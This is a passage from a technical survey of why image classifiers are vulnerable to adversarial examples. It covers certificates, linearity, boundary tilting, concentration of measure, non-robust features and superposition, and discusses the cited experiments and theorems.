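These gaps are between different networks, so they don't measure how loose the certificates are. Part of the difference may arise because the constraints that make a network certifiable also make it less accurate or less robust. The rest would be apparent robustness in the adversarially trained networks that either exists but can't be proved, or would disappear under a stronger attack. Separating these possibilities would require attacking and certifying the same network at the same perturbation budget.

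As Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently mistakes a cat for a dog can have a valid certificate that it will make the same mistake after any small change to the picture. Certified accuracy excludes such errors by counting only predictions that are both correct and certified, but this requires a test set with known labels. For a new photograph without a label, the certificate guarantees only stability.

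A certificate's guarantee also depends on the software that computes it. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but real certifiers round their numbers and sometimes contain bugs. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a published certifier certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a budget of 1.58, although an attack found adversarial examples within that budget for an even larger share of the images. They also warn that a common method of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large. Talluri cites a separate benchmark that uncovered bugs in three established verifiers. An adversarial example is much easier to check, since it takes only one run of the classifier.

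## Mathematical accounts of why small changes suffice

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. A number drawn at random is practically never rational, yet rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to it. A classifier could likewise be right almost everywhere and still have an error very close to every input. The comparison does not explain why training would produce such a classifier.

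### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity account assumes that a network's scores respond almost linearly to changes near an input, and that the input has many values that can all change at once. Under an l-infinity bound of ε, each value can change by at most ε, so a linear score with weights w can shift by up to ε‖w‖₁. This equals εmn for n values with an average weight size of m. The shift grows with n, while the largest change to any one value stays at ε. With enough values, the shift should be large enough to change the label.

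Networks are nearly linear because designers choose parts that are easy to train. As evidence of this near-linearity, Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten digit along the sign of the gradient and plotted a network's class scores. The scores changed almost linearly with step size, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of steps, which doesn't fit the view that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

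The account also covers transfer. If all networks trained on a task resemble the same linear classifier, a perturbation aligned with that classifier's weights should fool them in the same way. On digits perturbed to fool a deep network, a simple linear classifier chose the same wrong label as the deep network in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong. The same comparison gave 54.3% for a strongly non-linear classifier, which is confident only near a learned center.

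Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the original score, w·x, also grows with n. If an image gets more pixels of the same kind, the ratio between w·x and εmn stays constant. They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an l2 norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel at either size.

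*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula that helps show when dimension matters. Changing every value of an input x by 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁ is enough to reverse the score of a linear classifier with weights w. If w points in a random direction relative to x, the terms of w·x mostly cancel, and the required change shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of input values. The required change doesn't shrink if the weights match a pattern that the enlarged image repeats over more pixels. The linearity argument therefore needs a third premise, that the score is small because many of its terms cancel.

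That premise can fail completely. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of 100-by-100 images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on them gives the left half no weight and every pixel in the right half equal weight. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, which means changing 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each. The classifier is linear and its inputs have over three times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, yet it has no adversarial examples at any ordinary perturbation budget.

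*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the other premise. Networks made of ReLU units are exactly linear within regions of input space, and the paper computes where a straight line crosses from one region to the next. An input and its fast-gradient-sign adversarial example lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linearity account, but it refutes only the strict version, in which both points share a region. The account needs only approximate linearity, and a function can pass through many regions and stay close to a straight line if its slope changes little at each crossing.

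### Boundaries tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin propose that training places the decision boundary too close to the data, in directions where the data barely vary.

Suppose two numbers, a and b, describe each image, where a is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and b is always 0. The boundary a = 0 is at distance 1 from every image. If the boundary is tilted by an angle θ, the score of an image becomes a cos θ + b sin θ. Since b is always 0, every image keeps its label at any tilt below 90 degrees, but its distance to the boundary falls to cos θ, which is 0.017 at 89 degrees. An attacker can then cross the boundary by slightly changing b, which never varies in the data.

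Real data vary at least a little in most directions, so tilting the boundary changes some labels, but it can change very few. For normally distributed data with a millionth as much variance along the second axis as along the first, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs but brings the boundary about six times closer to the class averages.

Overfitting can cause the tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their black-and-white images with noise but kept the original labels. A classifier trained with regularization, a penalty that discourages fitting every example, tilted 3 degrees from the line between the class averages. Without regularization, the classifier fit the noise images perfectly by using directions along which the images vary little, and it tilted 87 degrees. Its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like random noise,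 much like those that fool deep networks. In a more extreme case, they rescaled MNIST before training so that every direction had equal variance. The classifier's error rate was 1.5%, but perturbations of around 10⁻¹⁸ changed its labels.

The mathematics covers only linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin hypothesize that deep networks have a curved version of the same fault, but they didn't know how to regularize a deep network against it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt. This would explain why, in its experiments, adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lie closer to real images.

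### Errors close to every point

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) focus on the input space rather than the classifier. They argue that in a space of many dimensions, even a very small set of misclassified inputs can be close to almost every input.

The data are random points in 500 dimensions, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same center. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. A network with two hidden layers trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers then ran projected gradient descent from points on the inner sphere, returning to the sphere after each step so that the true label could not change. They still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000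 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The cause is concentration of measure, which means that in many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any equator. On an ordinary globe, a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface is far from most places. The straight-line distance from the equator to its edge is 1.27 times the globe's radius. In 500 dimensions, on a sphere of radius 1, a random point's height above the equator is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap covering 1% of the surface therefore begins at a height of only 0.104. Since nearly every point is close to the equator, nearly every point is also about 0.1 from the cap.

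An older theorem in geometry shows that a cap is the best case. Among all sets with a given share of the surface, the cap is the one furthest from the other points on average. So if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

however the errors are arranged.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error, n = 500 |
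|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |

A classifier with a 1% error rate would have to reduce it to about 1 in 600,000 to double the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that their measured distances were all close to the limit set by their error rates.

The theorem applies only if the classifier makes errors. A perfect classifier for this task measures the length of the input, and a simpler network with squared units learned to do this with unlimited training points. The network's boundary is an ellipsoid, Σαᵢzᵢ² = 1, where the zᵢ are rotated coordinates, and the classifier is perfect if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. When the network was trained on a million points, well over half of its coefficients fell outside this range, but it made no mistakes on 20 million test points. A typical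 point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so coefficients that are too large and too small average out. An attacker can undo this averaging by moving the point towards a single coordinate with a bad coefficient.

Ordinary training can create these errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network at a perfect solution and continued training, the average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports that a different method, trained on a modest amount of data, classifies the two spheres with almost no errors, natural or adversarial. The method uses the fact that random points on the same sphere are nearly all the same distance apart, about 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer.

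### Limits that hold for any classifier

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* generalizes the sphere argument to any concentrated space, meaning one where any set containing at least half of the inputs is close to most inputs. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, expanding that error region slightly makes it cover half the space, and expanding it slightly again makes it cover nearly all of it. For example, if inputs have n independent parts, an attacker needs to change only on the order of √n parts to turn almost any input into one the classifier gets wrong. For 3,072 parts, √n is about 55, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant.

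Two other results don't require the classifier to make any errors at first. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider images in the cube where every value lies between 0 and 1. They assume that the images of a class are spread out, with a density never more than U times that of uniform noise. They also assume that the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of the cube, which must hold for every class except possibly one. A random image of the class is then either mislabelled or has an adversarial example within an l2 distance of ε with probability at least

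$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If the class fills the cube evenly, U is 1, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 gives a probability of at least 93%. A budget of 1 gives 99.97%, whatever the number of pixels. But the result depends heavily on U. If the images of a class fill only half the range of each of their 3,072 values, U is 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18.4, which is close to the typical distance of 22.6 between two images of random noise. In l-infinity, the same formula guarantees nothing at 8/255 even when U is 1. Shafahi and colleagues say this weakness comes from the cube itself, because they can construct sets that nearly match the bound.

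Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a smooth generator makes the images. It takes a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution and turns them into an image, and its Lipschitz constant is L. If no label covers more than half of the images, then the distance r from an image to the nearest generated image with a different label satisfies

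$$P(r\le\eta)\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

At η = 2L, the probability is at least 83%. If L is 1 and images are scaled to have the same typical length as the random input, that length is about √d. A perturbation that changes the label of most images then needs to be only 2% as long as the image when d = 10,000, but 20% as long when d = 100. This formula simplifies a sharper bound, which gives 95% at η = 2L for two equally common labels. The sharper bound is exact if the generator always stretches distances by exactly L and the label boundary is flat in the generator's input space, even if the boundary is curved in image space.

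Fawzi and colleagues also show that their assumptions imply transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on a share δ of images, the probability that one small perturbation changes both labels is at most 2δ below the bound for one classifier. They also prove that a classifier can limit what an attacker gains by using images the generator could not make. If it first replaces each input with the nearest image the generator could make, it keeps at least half of the robustness it has when the attacker is restricted to generated images.

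### Whether natural images meet the assumptions

A correct labelling is also a classifier, so the last two theorems apply to it as well. If their assumptions held for photographs at small distances, most photographs would be close to an image with a truly different label, and a person would have to label the two differently. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small perturbations fool people too, or no smooth generator with many random inputs can describe natural images. The theorems that start from an error rate lead to a similar conclusion, since people also mislabel some photographs. To the extent that people's labels are stable within the usual budgets, natural images probably aren't concentrated at those distances.

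Measurements of the images support this. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of one class vary in only about 20 independent directions. If a generator needs only 20 random inputs and L is 1, a perturbation of 2L is nearly half the length of a typical image, which is too large to count as a small change.

Gilmer and colleagues checked MNIST by constructing artificial sets of errors. One set, lying along the direction in which the digits vary most, contained 1% of the digits and was at an average l2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. A classifier with a similar error rate could therefore be about five times as robust on this data. A second artificial set, placed along a direction of low variance, contained only 0.01% of the digits but had an average distance of 0.084. This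 fits boundary tilting, which would predict that the location of errors can affect robustness much more than their number.

Shafahi and colleagues separated the effect of resolution from that of the data by replacing each MNIST pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the l2 perturbation needed to defeat the best possible classifier. The image's l2 norm also doubles, so higher resolution doesn't make robust classification harder. Adversarially trained networks followed the predicted doubling, but ordinary networks became much easier to fool, which suggests that their training was the cause.

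CIFAR-10 photographs have almost the same number of values as MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least part of this difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 photographs, which spreads each class more widely. Some of the vulnerability on CIFAR-10 could therefore be unavoidable, though nobody can calculate how much without knowing the true distribution of photographs.

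In the geometric account of Salvatore and colleagues, the region that an ordinary network confidently assigns to "cat" extends in nearly every direction of image space, so any picture of a dog should be close to it. They illustrate this with a random ellipsoid in a 3,072-dimensional space. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds about 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random point, which is about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions and about 50 for one with all of them. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, still four times the longest perturbation allowed by a budget of 8/255, so the model reproduces the trend but not the size of the effect.

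### Training that stops at the weaker feature

Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyze the training process. Each input in their model is a row of patches, like small squares of a photograph, and each class has two features. The robust feature, such as a cat's ears, is strong but appears in few patches. The non-robust feature, such as a faint texture, is weak and appears in all the other patches. Every patch also contains random noise. The attacker's budget is about as large as the weak feature and much smaller than the strong one.

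A network could reach almost zero training loss using either feature alone. Li and Li prove that a two-layer convolutional network nearly always comes to rely on the weak one under standard training. Its clean accuracy is then close to perfect, but its robust accuracy is close to zero. The attacker replaces the weak feature in each patch with that of another class. This perturbation doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it should transfer to any network that has learned the same features.

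The proof compares how fast two weights grow. Early in training, the weight on each feature grows at a rate proportional to the weight's square times the sum of the cubes of the feature's strengths over all patches. In the simulation, the robust feature has strength 2 in one patch, so its sum is 8. The non-robust feature has strength 1 in 15 patches, so its sum is 15. If both weights started equal and kept growing this way, the non-robust weight would become infinite before the robust one reached 2.2 times its starting value. In practice, the network soon classifies the training data correctly and the loss falls towards zero, so learning nearly stops before the network has learned the robust feature.

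The outcome depends on the assumption that the weak feature has the larger sum in the data. If the strong feature had the larger sum, the same equations would favour it. The proof also assumes a shallow network and features that don't overlap. The companion theorem, that adversarial training leads to a robust network, uses a one-step attack.

The claim that this network has a robust solution also seems to have a gap. The network's score for a class adds up that class's feature over all patches, so an attacker could add a little of another class's strong feature to every patch. Under the paper's assumption that the weak feature has the larger sum, these small additions would outweigh the few patches where the true feature appears. A classifier that ignored faint signals would resist this attack, so the data contain a usable robust feature, but the network in the proof has no threshold to filter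 them out. The result about standard training doesn't depend on this claim.

### Unavoidable, or an accident of training

The theorems of Shafahi et al. and Fawzi et al. imply that every classifier is vulnerable if the data meet their assumptions. The sphere theorem and its generalization imply this only for classifiers that still make errors, so better accuracy would be a remedy, though a difficult one to achieve. In the other accounts, vulnerability is avoidable and results from how people build and train networks. This includes the linearity account, since Goodfellow et al. note that a network with a hidden layer can represent a robust function if it has enough units, although nothing in training favors that function.

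A single classifier with ordinary clean accuracy and valid robustness certificates for nearly all test images would show that vulnerability is avoidable for that dataset and perturbation budget. Failing to find one would prove little, because the training methods might be the cause. A weaker test is to compare networks with the same clean error rate. If that error rate makes nearby errors unavoidable, changing the training method shouldn't move the errors much further from the inputs. But Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training on MNIST had increased robustness without reducing the test error.

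We can distinguish between two explanations by examining what the perturbations contain. If the decision boundary is tilted, a perturbation follows directions that are almost useless for predicting the labels of new images. If the network has learned weak but real features, the perturbation contains patterns that do predict the class the network switches to. To test this, one could train a new network on perturbed images whose labels match only the perturbation, then test it on unaltered photographs. The new network should do no better than guessing if the tilted boundary is the cause, and clearly better if the weak features are.

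## Experiments on what the perturbations exploit

A network trained only on perturbed images, with labels that look wrong to a person, can still classify many ordinary photographs correctly. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed this on CIFAR-10 and a set of animal photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They concluded that perturbations often contain patterns that people can't see but that predict the assigned label in real data.

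### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A measure of how furry an image looks would be a feature. For a positive number ρ, a feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label at least that strongly:

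$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho.$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for a positive γ, if a correlation of at least γ remains after an attacker has changed every input in the worst way the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered data, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. For a linear feature with weights w, the dual-norm rule implies that the attacker can lower y f(x) by ε‖w‖q on every input. This reduces the feature's usefulness from ρ to ρ − ε‖w‖q, so the correlation reverses when ε‖w‖q exceeds ρ. For example, if the usefulness is 0.5, a shift of 0.2 leaves a correlation of 0.3, while a shift of 0.8 changes it to −0.3.

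This definition also admits some odd cases, one of which Ilyas and colleagues credit to Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). It adds a robust feature to a pattern that is easy to change but unrelated to the label. The sum still predicts the label, but an attacker can reverse that prediction by changing the pattern. A network that learned only from changes to the pattern would do no better than guessing on new images, so the training experiments are a stricter test than the definition.

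The paper's mathematical model, with two normally distributed classes, shows how real data could contain non-robust features. Suppose two numbers describe each input. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first number alone gives the right label 84% of the time and the second 98%, so a good classifier relies mostly on the second. The best linear classifier weights each number by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. The average input of each class is then only 0.125 from the decision boundary, although the two class averages are about 2 apart. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary also puts weight on a direction in which the data barely vary, but in their account that direction is almost useless for predicting the label, whereas here it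 is more predictive than the other direction.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues built their training set as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, either at random or by always taking the next class in a fixed order. In CIFAR-10's order, every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Perturb the image until the network favors the target, within an l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 or 3 for the animal photographs.
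4. Store the perturbed image with the target as its label.

They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on animal photographs, nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

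Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The new network could not have learned this much from perturbations made of directions that are useless for new images, so boundary tilting cannot be the full explanation. The networks also scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so the result probably doesn't depend on quirks of the usual test images.

The next-class version is the stronger evidence. Its training images pair the visible content of each class with the same wrong label every time, so a network that had learned only that content would label every test cat a deer and score close to zero. Ilyas and colleagues found that the new network matched 43.7% of the true test labels, but only 16.2% when they shifted the test labels by one class in the same way. When they repeated the experiment with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network, the new network instead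 matched 5.8% of the true labels and 65.5% of the shifted ones.

### Removing the non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they recorded an adversarially trained network's activations, the numbers it computes from an image, in the last layer before the class scores. They then altered a different, randomly chosen image until its activations nearly matched those of the first, and gave it the first image's label. Any pattern that the adversarially trained network ignored should still come from the random image, so it should be unrelated to the label. As a control, they built a second set the same way using an ordinary network's activations.

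| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images built with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images built with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the data raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.5% to 48.2%. The result was similar when the new network had a different architecture, so the images probably didn't just encode the old network's weights. However, they came from adversarial training, and Ilyas and colleagues compare the procedure to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a partly robust network from suitable images, but it doesn't provide a way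 to find those images without first training a robust network.

### Replies from other researchers

The online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper in August 2019. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) thanked the commenters for replicating and extending the results.

The most direct challenge to Ilyas and colleagues came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and training a new network on them did not produce a good classifier. These perturbations therefore exploited faults in a particular network, not patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim that non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples, and that this source alone would keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages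 the use of those features. They also count Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since the perturbations that didn't transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing.

Another objection is that in the random-target dataset, a perturbation towards "deer" might add a trace of visible deer, which the new network could learn from. *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), also by Gabriel Goh, showed that such traces can account for a small amount of test accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the next-class dataset controls for this, because its visible content consistently points to the wrong class. Their own experiments suggest that the effect is real but limited. When the random-target perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, and so should have contained mostly robust features, a new network reached 25.2% test accuracy, compared with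 63.3% for ordinary perturbations.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it could also classify the original test set. Wallace sees the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from errors. This weakens any argument that relies only on how surprising it is that a network can learn from wrong labels. But when Ilyas and colleagues chose target classes at random, the information about the target class had to come from the perturbation. They used a trained network to create the perturbations, which could therefore reflect the effects of that kind of training as well as properties of photographs.

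### The same features under other learning methods

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary supervised training. They built robust and non-robust image sets with the activation-matching procedure, then trained networks on them using three methods that don't need labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to altered versions of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove noise. Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and compared its accuracy with the accuracy the same method achieved when trained on natural images.

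On CIFAR-10, the robust images gave at least 79% of the accuracy of natural images under every method, while the non-robust images gave as little as 31%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust images gave 65% of the accuracy of natural images with supervised training but 14% with a diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

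This conclusion uses a stricter standard than the original definition, which requires only that a feature correlate with the label. Training without labels does little to make a network preserve a faint pattern. Filling in patches, for example, trains a network to predict pixel values, which a faint pattern hardly affects. The appearance of the images could also explain part of the drop. The non-robust Tiny ImageNet pictures that Li and colleagues show started from random noise and still look like noise. Ilyas and colleagues had found that even supervised accuracy fell from 87.7% to 45.6% when they built non-robust CIFAR-10 images from noise, possibly because such images differ so much from the photographs in the test.

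Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack in l-infinity to attack networks trained on the robust images, and found little robustness. Ilyas and colleagues had measured robustness in l2 and run up to 2,500 steps of projected gradient descent without reducing accuracy much further. Both results can be correct because the norms differ, but training on the robust images doesn't give general protection.

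### Three features in two dimensions

Other researchers look for the cause inside the network. Many researchers think that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and they call that direction a feature. Ilyas and colleagues instead use the word for a function of the input. A layer with m activations has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more features than that, which is called superposition, some of them must overlap. Superposition is common in practice. For example, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 activations. The overlap usually does little harm because most features are absent from any one input.

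The smallest example has three classes and two activations. Let the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ measure the evidence for each class, so that the correct label is the class with the largest value. The network assigns a direction to each class:

$$v_1=(1,0),\qquad v_2=(0,1),\qquad v_3=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1).$$

It stores the input as h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ and computes each class's score as the dot product of h with that class's direction. The third direction overlaps positively with the first and negatively with the second, so

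$$z_1=x_1+\frac{x_3}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2=x_2-\frac{x_3}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_3=x_3+\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

If the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0, the scores for classes 1 and 2 are 0.5 and 0.6, and the network correctly answers 2. Raising x₃ by 0.1 lowers the score for class 2 to 0.53 and raises the score for class 1 to 0.57, while the score for class 3 is only 0.03. The network now answers 1, although the evidence for classes 1 and 2 hasn't changed and class 2 still has the most. With three activations and three perpendicular directions, the same change would have affected only z₃.

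The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. If v₃ pointed halfway between v₁ and v₂, raising x₃ would increase both scores equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) includes both arrangements.

Many small overlaps between features can add up. If 100 other features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising all of them by 0.01 moves the target's score by 0.1, ten times as much as raising the target's own input by 0.01. The linearity account uses similar arithmetic, but superposition may explain where the many small weights come from.

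### Interventions on small networks

Researchers can control superposition in small artificial networks and see whether robustness changes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, introduced this approach. The networks had to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Making features rarer led the networks to store more of them in the same space, and vulnerability to l2 attacks more than tripled as this superposition formed.

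Gorton and Lewis (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, 2025) repeated this with 100 features and 20 activations, using a stronger attack. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was present from 10% to 100% of the time. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing how often features appear also changes the inputs under attack, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the networks with rarer features look more robust, so the results would understate the effect.

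In the reverse experiment, adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension, and ordinary networks had about twice as much overlap between features as robust ones. But the robust networks often withstood attacks better than their remaining superposition would predict, so the amount of superposition alone does not determine vulnerability.

Stevinson and colleagues used a classification task like the three-class example, with k classes and m activations. The true label follows from a rule, so they could recompute it after every perturbation and count only real errors. When m equalled k, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer activations than classes, robust accuracy fell steeply:

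| Robust accuracy | 1 class per activation | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 activations | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 activations | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

In this setting, superposition causes the vulnerability. The data allow a robust classifier, and a network with enough capacity learns one.

The paper also derives the best l2 perturbation for moving an input from class s to class t. If W is the matrix that turns inputs into activations and v is the direction of each class, the perturbation is

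$$\delta\;\propto\;W^{\top}(v_t-v_s).$$

In the example, the attack from class 2 to class 1 changes x₁, x₂ and x₃ in the ratio 1 to −1 to 1.41, so the largest change is to the input that is evidence for neither class. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent matched the formula closely, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions averaged 0. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is just the gradient of the gap between two scores, so a gradient attack should follow it whether or not features overlap.

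An independent replication in 2026 confirmed the main results on these small networks. It also showed this limitation, because the perturbations matched the formula even in networks without superposition, where the attacks failed. Robust accuracy fell as classes per activation increased, and with four classes per activation it was 18.7% for two activations and 30.1% for five. However, the values differed from the original's. With five activations and two classes for each, robust accuracy was 70.5% in the replication and 87.2% in the original. The replicators trained their networks for longer. They also used random starting points and repeated attacks, which the original paper describes but its released code left out. The weaker attack in that code probably made some of the original networks look more robust than they were.

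### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody has yet changed the superposition throughout a large image classifier and measured the effect on its robustness. Gorton and Lewis studied the reverse, how superposition varies with robustness, by comparing versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different l2 budgets. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct another network's activations from a small number of features. At the same number of features per image, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

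Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial training was an intervention, so it probably did cause the better reconstruction, but they assume that better reconstruction indicates less superposition. A robust network might also have simpler activations because it responds to fewer details of the image. Iterative attacks increased the number of active autoencoder features per image in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, while one-step attacks increased it only to 128. This fits the idea that strong attacks work by activating many features at once, but a perturbation could also activate more features simply because it produces unusual activations.

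Stevinson and colleagues altered superposition in part of an image classifier by training vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, this layer had between 2 and 10 activations. In one example, a perturbation that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlap between the class directions. Across many attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on classes other than the original and the target was 0.89 with two activations and 0.16 with ten.

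Overlap in the last layer therefore shapes the perturbations, but it does not seem to determine how vulnerable the classifier is. With an l-infinity budget of 2/255, accuracy under attack was 11.5% for the narrowest layer and 13.8% for the widest. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1% over the same range, so the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues argue from the low accuracy under attack at every width that vulnerability isn't just a result of reduced capacity. The same figures show that, in contrast to the small networks, this classifier didn't become robust when every class had its own dimension in the last layer. Its vulnerability could still come from superposition in earlier layers, or mainly from another cause. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient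 for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

In a related experiment without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the effective number of dimensions in the activations from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Ordinary training settings can therefore produce the same pattern of interference without a built-in bottleneck. The correlation again measures the pattern of the perturbations, not how easily they succeed.

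### Why perturbations transfer

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to shared data. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn some of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features should fool both. To test this, they trained five network architectures on the next-class dataset made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that then classified ordinary photographs more accurately were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. The correlation covers only five architectures, and some of them may simply resemble the ResNet-50 more than others do.

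In a causal test on small networks, Stevinson and colleagues varied which features tended to occur together in the training data and trained networks from different random starting weights. When features were independent, each network arranged its directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing features raised transfer to 33%. Arranging them in a circle, so that each tended to occur with its neighbours, raised it to 98%, and the networks learned nearly the same arrangement of directions. Rotating the whole arrangement makes no difference, because the best perturbation depends only on the angles between directions.

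The replication found the same trend but different percentages. It also found an exception to the idea that a network keeps co-occurring features separate. When the network had limited capacity, these features could collapse onto a single direction.

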